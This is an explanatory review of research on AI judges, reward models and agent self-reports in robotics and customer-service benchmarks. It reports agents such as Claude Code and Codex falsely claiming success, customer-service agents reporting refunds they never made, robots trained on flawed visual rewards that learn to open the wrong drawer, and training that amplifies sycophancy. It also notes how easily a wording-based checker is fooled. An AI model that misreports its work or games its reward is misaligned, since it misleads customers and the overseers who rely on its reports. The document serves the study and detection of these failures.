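The researchers then asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans, but it made up a firm grip on the closed drawer's handle and a pull. Its description of the successful attempt stopped just before the robot took hold of the handle. In the monkey video, it said the gripper lowered the toy onto the cloth. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens in such a scene. The drawer videos show missed-evidence errors. The monkey video is a less clear case because Lee and colleagues call the hovering obvious in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another.

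These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such errors are. On the researchers' own benchmark of 2,831 clips, the model was off by an average of 0.91 points and ranked 11th of 22. Their own judge, RoboReward 8B, ranked first with an average error of 0.67. A robot trained on its scores also learned more than one trained on Gemini's, as the next section describes. But in FailBench, RoboReward 8B scored 0.62 on judging plain success or failure, while the model it was built from scored 0.68.

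The training data may explain part of this. Most public recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a video with an instruction that it doesn't satisfy. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". A judge can learn from these pairs to compare the instruction with the objects, which general models already do fairly well, but it can't learn what a slipping grasp looks like. The researchers also cut some successful videos short, which produces unfinished attempts but no botched ones.

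Guo and colleagues needed a model to pick out the successes among their imaginary attempts. An off-the-shelf model wasn't accurate enough, so they trained it further on real attempts that people had labelled. They passed an attempt only if the model's probability for the answer "yes" exceeded a set threshold. They report that this substantially reduced false passes.

Suppose that 100 of 500 imaginary attempts are successes. A lenient threshold might pass 90 of them along with 40 of the 400 failures, making 69% of the selected attempts real successes. A strict threshold might pass 60 successes and 8 failures, raising the share to 88%. Balanced accuracy falls from 90% to 79%, but the strict threshold is the better choice here. It discards 30 more successes, but the computer can generate replacements, whereas every failure that passes becomes an example for the robot to imitate.

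A threshold works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. It wouldn't have caught the error about the closed drawer, which received the highest possible score. A threshold also doesn't help when the video itself is wrong. Guo and colleagues used their world model to replay 50 real interactions, 20 of which had failed. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes, so a judge could have described those videos perfectly and still been wrong about the robot. After they added ordinary attempts, including failures, to the training data, the model showed only one of the 20 as a success.

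### What the robot's joints can reveal

Many robots also use readings of their own movements to decide whether they succeeded. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) investigated how many of the failures missed by such checks could be caught afterwards. Bedi simulated ALOHA, a robot with two arms, on two tasks: passing a cube from one gripper to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Small random changes in the position and friction of the objects caused some attempts to fail. Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that the robot's own check had passed. The simulator's record of where the objects ended up showed that 238 of the cube attempts and 159 of the peg attempts had failed.

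Bedi then trained two simple classifiers for each task. One used only the speeds of the arm joints. The other used three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position, and size in pixels. On 150 attempts set aside for testing, the joint-speed classifier caught 97% of the false passes with the cube but only 65% with the peg, where it also rejected 19% of the real successes. The image classifier caught 99% with the cube and 94% with the peg.

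Bedi treats the figures for joint data as upper bounds, for three reasons. First, failures with the cube changed the weight the arm was carrying, so they were ordinary mishaps that a loose check had let through, and hardly silent. Second, the differences in joint speed were only about one part in a thousand, and the simulator added no sensor noise, which would hide them on a real robot. Third, the program controlling the arm was given the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path showed how far the peg had shifted, which was related to whether the insertion would work. The path of a robot that had to find the peg might not show this.

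The image classifier scored 94% while the judges scored near chance on assembly, but it was trained for one task, with one camera and a brightly coloured object, and the only kind of failure was a peg that ended up away from its socket. The result shows that a simple program can find evidence that is in the image when it has been trained where to look, not that a camera could detect a peg stuck a millimetre short. Force readings might detect that, but they made no measurable difference when Bedi added them to the joint data. That test was also simulated and used the same two tasks, so the question remains open for real assembly.

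### Failures that were in the agent's own images

General-purpose agents now control robots, and the agent that acts often also decides when the task is finished. Bai and colleagues had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carry out 30 simulated tasks, such as building a chain of dominoes or finding a hidden egg. Each agent attempted every task with 13 different sets of robot commands, for a total of 390 attempts per agent. An attempt continued until the agent declared success, gave up or ran out of time. A separate program determined the true outcome from the objects' recorded positions, without telling the agent.

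Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by falsely claiming to have completed the task, and Codex 70.9%. Overall, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims were false, as were 21.8% of Codex's. The agents had automatically received new images from all cameras after every movement of the arm. To check whether the failures had been visible, the researchers gave the last of these images and the instruction to GPT-6 Astra in a new session and asked whether the task had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra judged that the task had failed in 70.2% of the cases where Claude Code had falsely claimed success, and in 80.9% of those where Codex had.

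Codex ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the judge of its claims was the same model looking at the same final images. In the domino task, Codex reported that it had set up the chain and mentioned that one domino had fallen over. The fresh judge pointed out that the fallen domino meant there was no continuous chain, a conclusion Codex hadn't drawn.

This experiment separates unused evidence from missing evidence better than any benchmark score. If the fresh judge spots the failure, the evidence was in the images; otherwise, the evidence may have been missing or the fresh judge may have overlooked it too. The percentages cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. In six others, such as playing a tune on a xylophone or working out which of three beakers holds acid, a final image can't reliably show whether the agent succeeded, and the judge rejected many true completions. The researchers left these out, along with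 one task that neither agent completed. Over all 30 tasks, missing evidence would account for a larger share of the errors.

On the 23 tasks, the judge also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. If the rates for Claude Code held for all its claims, discarding the ones the judge rejects would raise the share of true claims from 74% to about 90%. That estimate is optimistic given the tasks left out, but the check needs only one extra question per attempt. It is less clear why the agents didn't do this themselves. They made most of their false claims without looking again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex), but they already had the images. It may matter that the fresh judge had no plan to carry out and only one question to answer.

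Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and placement as it happened, using the robot's readings and cameras. The checks matched human labels 97% of the time for grasps and 80% for placements. When the system reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed attempts that the agent claimed to have completed dropped from 87.5% to 81.2%, and to 75.0% with automatic retries. The success rate stayed at 73.3% with reports and fell to 66.7% with retries.

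The improvement in false claims is smaller than it sounds. Each version ran on 60 attempts, and the percentages correspond to 14 false claims out of 16 failures without checks, 13 out of 16 with reports, and 15 out of 20 with retries. The share was lowest with retries because there were more failures, although there was one more false claim than without checks. Only two of the 32 automatic corrections fixed a failed grasp. Even perfect checks of this kind would miss some failures, because a robot can set every domino upright but too far apart for the chain to fall.

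## A robot trained on a visual reward that opens the wrong drawer

Laboratories that use a vision model to judge a robot often want to train the robot on the model's verdicts too. This can work well even when many of the verdicts are wrong. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on the 1-to-5 scores of their judge, RoboReward 8B. The arm's success rate at pulling out a drawer rose from 10% to 80% over 20 test trials, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards and 45% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. Its success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with the person's rewards and 10% with Gemini's. In separate simulations, reward models that scored recorded attempts more accurately also produced more successful robots (a correlation of 0.83). Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy on recordings is a good guide to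 its usefulness in training.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, present a competing reward model of the same name, trained on more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. Robometer estimates the probability that a robot has succeeded from eight frames of its attempt. With its scores as the reward, a real arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20% to 85%. With a smaller version of RoboReward, the same arm reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. To prevent this in Robometer, Liang and colleagues included pairs of recordings from different tasks in its training and taught it to give no credit to a recording that didn't match the instruction.

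*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Robometer still has the same weakness. It also found that training can make a robot act on the wrong object more often even as its success rate rises.

### Three outcomes for every attempt

Their main task uses a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer starts partly open. The robot's instruction is "open the middle drawer". The simulator records the exact position of every drawer, which the reward models never receive, and a program uses these positions to give each attempt one of three labels:

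- A *success* leaves the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres open.
- A *wrong-object failure* doesn't achieve this, but opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.
- Every remaining attempt is an *other failure*. Most of these make little progress.

The robot's policy uses diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. Before any reinforcement learning, when the policy had learned only from demonstrations, 512 test attempts produced 88 successes (17.2%), 72 wrong-object failures (14.1%) and 352 other failures.

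Luo and colleagues then trained copies of this policy on different rewards. Some received Robometer's estimated probability of success and others received RoboReward 8B's score, both of which depend on appearance alone. A control group received a state-based reward equal to the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 millimetres, capped at 1. Each training run consisted of 5,040 simulated attempts, and the starting policy and training method were also the same for every reward, so any consistent difference between the groups must come from the reward.

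### What training changed

The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, on the same 512 test situations.

| Reward | Training runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer, the robot opened the right drawer in about 27% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in about 25%. Both figures rose in all five runs. Training on Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward on another machine, and the gap across all eight runs per reward was 8.3 points.

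They also tried a second starting policy, which had already had some training on both reward models. The effect was smaller, with wrong-object failures rising by 3.8 points under Robometer and falling by 1.6 points under a true reward. The test situations were the same before and after training, so the outcomes can be compared attempt by attempt. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly changed attempts that had achieved very little into ones where the robot performed the right action, though sometimes on the wrong drawer.

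To test whether this would carry over to a real robot, the researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They ran 120 trials with the original policy and 120 with the policies trained on each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points, but the range excludes zero. Successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward. The rise with Robometer could be chance, so the real trials are stronger evidence that wrong-object failures increased than that successes increased too.

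A person watching the videos can tell which drawer moved, so these are missed-evidence errors. The 2017 hand, by contrast, exploited something its evaluator couldn't see. Luo and colleagues rescored the same images of the drawer robot with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one (the wrong-object failures) averaged 0.60. Robometer detects that the robot is opening a drawer but doesn't reliably connect the instruction to a particular drawer. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake.

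Training on mismatched recordings evidently didn't teach Robometer to tell the right drawer from the wrong one. In tests by Liang and colleagues, when given two recordings from different tasks, it chose the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But recordings from different tasks usually differ in the action or the kind of object, so a model can tell them apart without identifying which of three similar drawers the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the same action on another object in the same scene.

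### Why Robometer looked accurate

Before using a reward model, a laboratory would normally check that it scores successes above failures. Robometer does well on this check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time on the starting policy's attempts (AUROC 0.850). But when the only failures counted are wrong-object ones, the AUROC is 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

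The first number hides the second because it averages over every pair of a success and a failure. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures, and F for all failures. If λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, then

A(S,F) = λ A(S,W) + (1 − λ) A(S,N)

where A is the AUROC for the two groups in brackets. Here λ is 72 / 424, or about 0.17, and the AUROC for successes against other failures is 0.914:

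A(S,F) = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The other failures make up 83% of the comparison and are easy to recognise, so they largely determine the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success. Something similar happened with the second starting policy. Across all the attempts Luo and colleagues collected from it and its trained versions, the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures, so attempts that opened the wrong drawer usually scored higher than successes.

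These results are compatible with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success after training. They measured how often the robots succeeded, and success rates also rose in the drawer experiments. A laboratory could confirm both of their findings on its own robot without learning that the robot had started opening the wrong drawer.

### Why both outcomes become more common

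The second common check is whether the robot succeeds more often after training. This catches the more familiar kind of failure, such as one in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a simulated robot had to assemble a nut. The reward predicted by a vision model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. With the drawers, the success rate rises along with the reward, so this check doesn't catch the failure.

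Luo and colleagues explain this with a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt x, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the score. Training tries to maximise

(average of r under π) − β KL(π‖π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) under π, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from where it started to increase the reward.

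To find the best policy, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. When this replaces r in the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel, leaving

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as updating a prior belief, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to whole trajectories.

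The following numbers are invented, but the starting shares are close to the real ones. To keep the calculation simple, all attempts with the same outcome get the same score, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score r | exp(r/β) | Share × exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.564 | 31% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.421 | 23% |
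| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.843 | 46% |

Successes score highest, but wrong-object failures also increase, from 14% to 23%. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is only about 0.25 here. In the real experiment, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

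Training harder can eventually reverse the result, depending on which outcome scores highest. If β falls to 0.02 in the example, successes rise to 94% and wrong-object failures fall to 6%. If the two scores are swapped, so that the wrong drawer earns 0.60 and the right one 0.55, successes still rise from 17% to 28% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.02, however, they fall to 9%, and wrong-object failures make up nearly all the rest.

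Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler version of the experiment. They froze the policy and trained only a small program that chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences the policy started from. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same rule to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. The paper also shows that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that agree before training, with no change for a model that never agrees. Likewise, the rule can't predict a trick that a robot's starting policy never performs.

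The main drawer experiments don't match the theory exactly, because their training method limits how fast the policy changes instead of using this penalty. To test the rule, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. The reweighting predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 points for successes and 10.2 for wrong-object failures.

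### Three predictions about stacking cubes

The researchers made those calculations after training, but for a second task they wrote down their predictions first. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The decoy was either blue or a slightly different red.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. If training made it favour one position, it would stack the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Wrong-object stacks would then trade off against successes, not against all other attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when a reddish decoy stood in that position, but not when the two cubes swapped places.

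In a third arrangement, the decoy was in the second position but varied between reddish and blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores. Since the policy chose the same position for both colours, the researchers expected the blue cases to outweigh the reddish ones and lead the robot to choose the target.

| Position of the target | Decoy | Predicted increase in wrong-object stacks? | Before and after training |
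|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reddish | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Reddish | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Reddish or blue | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated wrong-object stacks, so the robot could learn the task. The third prediction is the most impressive because a simpler use of the rule, treating each colour separately, gave the wrong answer for the reddish decoy.

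### Checking a reward before training on it

Developers can use this rule to test a proposed reward with only the starting policy. They run the policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward. The reward fails the test if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for this test, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

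In all nine experiments, the test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and seven of those predictions were made before training. However, the experiments are closely related, since they involve only two tasks and eight of them use some version of Robometer.

The hard part is deciding which attempts compete with each other. For the drawers, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts. The same comparison would have raised a false alarm in the second stacking arrangement, where wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, but training eliminated the wrong-object stacks. They avoided it because they had swapped the cubes and found that the policy chose by position. A developer who hasn't studied the starting policy this closely could easily make the wrong comparison.

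The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching videos, so the test also works on a real robot. On videos of the original policy's 120 Franka trials, Robometer gave the 10 wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for the 13 successes and 0.10 for all trials. The test would have flagged this reward without a simulator.

Several obvious remedies don't help once a reward has failed. Wrong-object failures and successes both increase throughout training, so stopping earlier reduces both. A stricter threshold, like the one Guo and colleagues used, would do little here, because 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest in the experiments with the second starting policy were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but this made the ranking worse.

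A different reward, from a small classifier trained on 384 attempts, did help. The classifier uses only camera images, but the simulator labelled its training examples by checking the state. From the second starting policy, training with this reward raised successes by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The reweighting rule had correctly predicted the direction but overestimated the gain in successes, at about 33 points. A few hundred labels may be a reasonable number to collect for one task, but some of these came from robots already trained on learned rewards, so the classifier's training data probably included the behaviour it needed to reject.

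### Putting the other drawers back

Their other repair needs no success labels. After each attempt, the program loads the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, leaves the robot and the middle drawer as they were in that frame, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show its arm in the same place but the drawer in its starting position, so there is no apparent progress to reward.

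On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. After training on the new scores, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done badly, wrong-object stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, policies trained on the new scores had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original scores. Their success rates were about the same.

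Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't solve the problem, so the improvement comes from resetting them. Luo and colleagues also tried withholding the reward whenever an unmentioned object had moved by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer that far. Resetting the drawers lets the robot bump into them without losing its reward for opening the right one.

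The method requires models of all the objects, a simulator that can restore earlier states, and a way to determine which objects the instruction refers to. It adds little computation, with eight more images per attempt. A developer with such a simulator could also reward true completion directly, which worked equally well and would be simpler for a single drawer. The method is more useful for training on many tasks, because it avoids having to define success for each one. It can't be used directly to train on a real robot, but policies can train in simulation and then move to the real arm, as they did here.

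It would also give wrong scores for tasks where the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a cup on top of the book it has to fetch. It doesn't help when the robot handles the right object badly and the reward model doesn't detect the error, as with a drawer that only looks open.

Resetting the scene also removes any evidence of side effects. A robot that opens both the middle and upper drawers gets full credit, because the upper drawer is back in place in the re-rendered image that Robometer scores. The true completion reward doesn't take the upper drawer into account either. Across all attempts, successful or not, the share that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres rose by 15.7 percentage points with the original Robometer scores, 4.7 with the re-rendered images and 5.0 with true completion.

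## Customer-service agents that report refunds that never happened

A robot doesn't usually describe what it has done, so an evaluator has to infer the result from images. A customer-service agent writes its own account of what it did, which the company can check against its database. Advani's study, the source of the missing $686 refund example, makes this comparison in two benchmarks, τ²-bench and AppWorld, which grade agents by the state they leave behind.

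### How the two benchmarks grade an attempt

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates service desks at an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read or change records only through a fixed set of tools. The shop has a database of 1,000 orders and a set of 115 tasks, which include returns, exchanges and cancellations.

For each task, the benchmark's designers wrote a reference sequence of tool calls. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, the database that results from these calls is the target. If D₀ is the starting database, the main grade is

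reward = 1 if D₀ after the agent's calls matches D₀ after the reference calls, and 0 otherwise

The agent's closing message has no effect on this comparison. A task can also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as a price, but the main reward for most tasks doesn't include this check. The telecom desk's grader instead runs short programs that test particular facts, such as whether the customer's phone has a connection.

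AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, which agents operate by writing code. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has 750 tasks and checks the final database against conditions that people wrote for each task.

A database comparison can still miss a false claim. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, documents a fault in a banking desk added later. The tool for reporting an interest discrepancy accepted the report but never saved it. The same faulty code built both the agent's database and the target, so the two matched. An agent could tell a customer that the report was on file and still pass when no report existed. The comparison also can't detect when an agent breaks a rule but leaves the right records, and an agent that does nothing passes some tasks in the original τ-bench.

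### One failed return, step by step

This example is invented but follows the shop's rules in τ²-bench. A customer wants to return a $245 jacket and have the money refunded to a credit card.

| Step | What happens | Order status in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer gives an email address and asks for the return | Delivered |
| First tool call | The agent finds the customer's account | Delivered |
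| Second tool call | The agent opens the order and sees that the jacket has arrived | Delivered |
| Confirmation | The agent lists the item and the refund method, and the customer agrees | Delivered |
| Closing message | The agent tells the customer that the return is submitted and $245 will go to the card | Delivered |

Before its closing message, the agent needed to make one more tool call to change the status to "return requested". Without that call, the database differs from the target and the reward is 0.

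If the agent makes the call but sends the refund to the customer's gift card, the reward is again 0, and the agent may again write that the return "has been submitted". This time the return exists, but the money goes to the wrong place. Both attempts count as false completion claims in Advani's data, although the agent invented an action only in the first.

### How often agents claimed success after failing

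Advani analyzed 9,876 graded attempts by eight models from the τ²-bench leaderboard, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed in 1,730 of them. A program then searched each failed attempt's closing message for phrases that suggest completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and for phrases that suggest an admission of failure or an unfinished task, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. A message with only completion phrases counted as a false completion claim, and one with only phrases of the second kind counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as unclear.

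| Desk | Attempts | Failures | False claims among failures | Honest failures | Unclear | False claims among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

To validate the labels, Advani had 200 of the failures checked by hand, half from each clear category. The human labels agreed with the program's on 91.5% (a kappa of 0.86) and with GPT-5's on 83.5%. The human check supports how the program classified the messages, but it doesn't establish how many of the claimed actions were never taken and how many were taken incorrectly.

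Some of the agents may not have made a mistake. If a task's target is wrong, an agent that does the right thing and reports it accurately can count as having made a false claim. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in the original τ-bench whose target required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Barres and colleagues revised the tasks for τ²-bench, but Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, later corrected more of the expected actions in *τ³-Bench*.

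The simulated customers also make mistakes, such as asking for something that contradicts their instructions. Barres and colleagues found mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. In Advani's data, agents failed about 22% of the time in both settings. If the customers in Advani's data were equally unreliable, more than half of these failures would involve a customer's mistake. This estimate is rough, because Barres and colleagues used an older agent model and only 50 to 100 conversations per setting. But the share of failures in which an agent reported an action it never took is probably lower than 45%.

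The share of failures that included a false claim also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

AppWorld provides cleaner labels, because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Advani used runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and kept only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Of 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success". Another 1,042 attempts by these designs stopped without recording a status. If those all failed too, about 49% of failures came with a false claim of success. The counts also imply that roughly 71% of the success reports were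 false, which is more relevant to someone relying on these reports.

### Why judges who read the transcript did badly

Advani then used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether the agent had completed the task in about 300 of the τ²-bench attempts. Each model also gave a confidence rating. None of them separated false claims from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65.

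Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 when it read the full transcript, and a checklist didn't change its score. It did best, at 0.640, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Among attempts that had failed, they gave the ones that ended by admitting failure higher failure scores than the ones that ended by claiming success, by an average of 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

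In another version, the judges also received the task's expected actions and grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, and Advani concludes that judges have the information they need but fail to use it, which would make these missed-evidence errors. However, Advani compares this score with the 0.640 for transcripts without a closing message. The fairer baseline is the full transcript's 0.576, which the extra information raised to 0.632. Advani also describes cutting tool results to 300 characters when preparing transcripts for other models. If the judges received the same shortened versions, they may not have seen some of the decisive evidence.

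Other judges have done better. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge detected every planted fault that left the reply unchanged. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a model judge generally detected false claims of success from the tool calls. For example, it flagged an agent that sent an email mentioning an attached handbook without attaching one. That judge had a specific criterion and could check it against a single tool call. Finding one wrong detail in a long airline booking is harder, and Advani's broad question about whether the task was complete gave the judges little help.

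The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is weak evidence that they were bad at recognising failure. The test compared false claims with honest failures, and both groups had failed. A perfect judge would mark every attempt as a failure and score about 0.5, because its ratings wouldn't separate the two groups. The judges also saw only which app functions the agent had called, so they often couldn't tell whether a payment was for the right amount.

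### A classifier that counts words

Advani's alternative was much simpler. It gives each word or pair of words in the closing message a weight, which in its basic form is

weight = (1 + ln n) × ln(N / d)

Here n is the number of times the word appears in this message, N is the number of messages, and d is the number that contain the word. A word or phrase that appears once gets a weight of about 0.1 if 900 of 1,000 messages contain it, and 3.0 if only 50 do. A standard classifier then learns which weights go with false claims and which with real successes. It takes about a millisecond per attempt, compared with about four seconds for a model judge, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

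The classifier may owe part of this score to recognising which desk a conversation came from. Telecom supplied 44% of the successes but only 15 of the 616 false claims. A program that flagged every attempt outside telecom would catch 97.6% of the false claims and wrongly flag 55.7% of the successes, which gives an AUROC of 0.71, or (1 + 0.976 − 0.557) / 2. When Advani trained the classifier on the airline desk and tested it on retail, or the reverse, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70, not far above the best judge. The simplest version recovered to 0.79 to 0.83 after 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new desk. Those labels have to come from checking the state, so the classifier can extend state inspection to more conversations but can't replace it.

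Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged 10% of attempts, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the judge 13%. About half of the classifier's flags were correct, as were 58% of the judge's. These figures imply how common false claims were in each test:

share of false claims = precision × share flagged / recall

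This gives the share of attempts containing a false claim as 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or 7%, in the classifier's test and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or 45%, in the judge's. When 45% of attempts contain a false claim, flagging 10% of attempts can find at most 22% of those that do. The classifier still looks better, but the tests were too different to support the claimed ratio.

The classifier's score of 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful than it sounds. The classifier used the sequence of app functions to tell failed agents that reported success from those that reported failure, which a company could do by reading the status field. The company would still need to know which reported successes were real, and Advani didn't test this on AppWorld.

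A classifier that relies on wording is also easy to fool. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. All 50 were now false claims, but the classifier gave only 10 a probability above 50% of being false. Nobody has reported training an agent against this classifier, but if someone did, the classifier would probably stop working quickly, because the agent could change its wording without issuing more refunds. The wording of false claims already differs between generations of models, and a classifier trained on agents from 2024 scored only about 0.7 on the newer ones.

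### Why telecom had so few false claims

On the telecom desk, the simulated customer can see part of the state because it has tools for checking and changing the phone's settings. It typically has instructions to consider the problem solved only when, for example, the status bar shows a signal. If the agent declares success too early, the customer can reply that there is still no signal. Advani suggests that this independent check reduces false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such desk.

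The labels may explain part of the difference. Barres and colleagues include a successful telecom conversation in which the agent closes by saying it is glad that reseating the SIM card "resolved your issue". That message contains none of Advani's completion phrases, which suit refunds and bookings better than repairs, so the same message after a failed repair would have counted as unclear. But even if every unclear telecom message was a false claim, the telecom share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

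Grading also matters because, on the telecom desk, the customer and the grader often apply nearly the same test for success, so an agent that satisfies the customer usually passes. A retail customer may be satisfied with a return that the grader fails because the refund went to the wrong payment method. The telecom customers also made serious mistakes less often, in 6% of conversations.

A better experiment would let retail customers look at their order page and leave everything else unchanged. If false claims then became rare, the likely reason would be that customers could see the state of their orders. Barres and colleagues hadn't yet given tools to retail or airline customers. A real shop could do this easily, since many customers can already look up their orders, but those customers may not look until long after the conversation.

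### What it costs to check a live service

Unlike a benchmark, a business doesn't have a target database for every task, and experience with τ-bench shows how hard it is to write correct targets even for 50 simulated requests. Checking the agent's claim is easier than checking the whole task. If the agent reports a $245 refund to a card, a program can look for a refund record with that amount and card without determining what the customer should have received. This would expose the missing jacket return, but it would miss an accurately reported refund that broke the company's rules, or an unwanted change the agent didn't mention.

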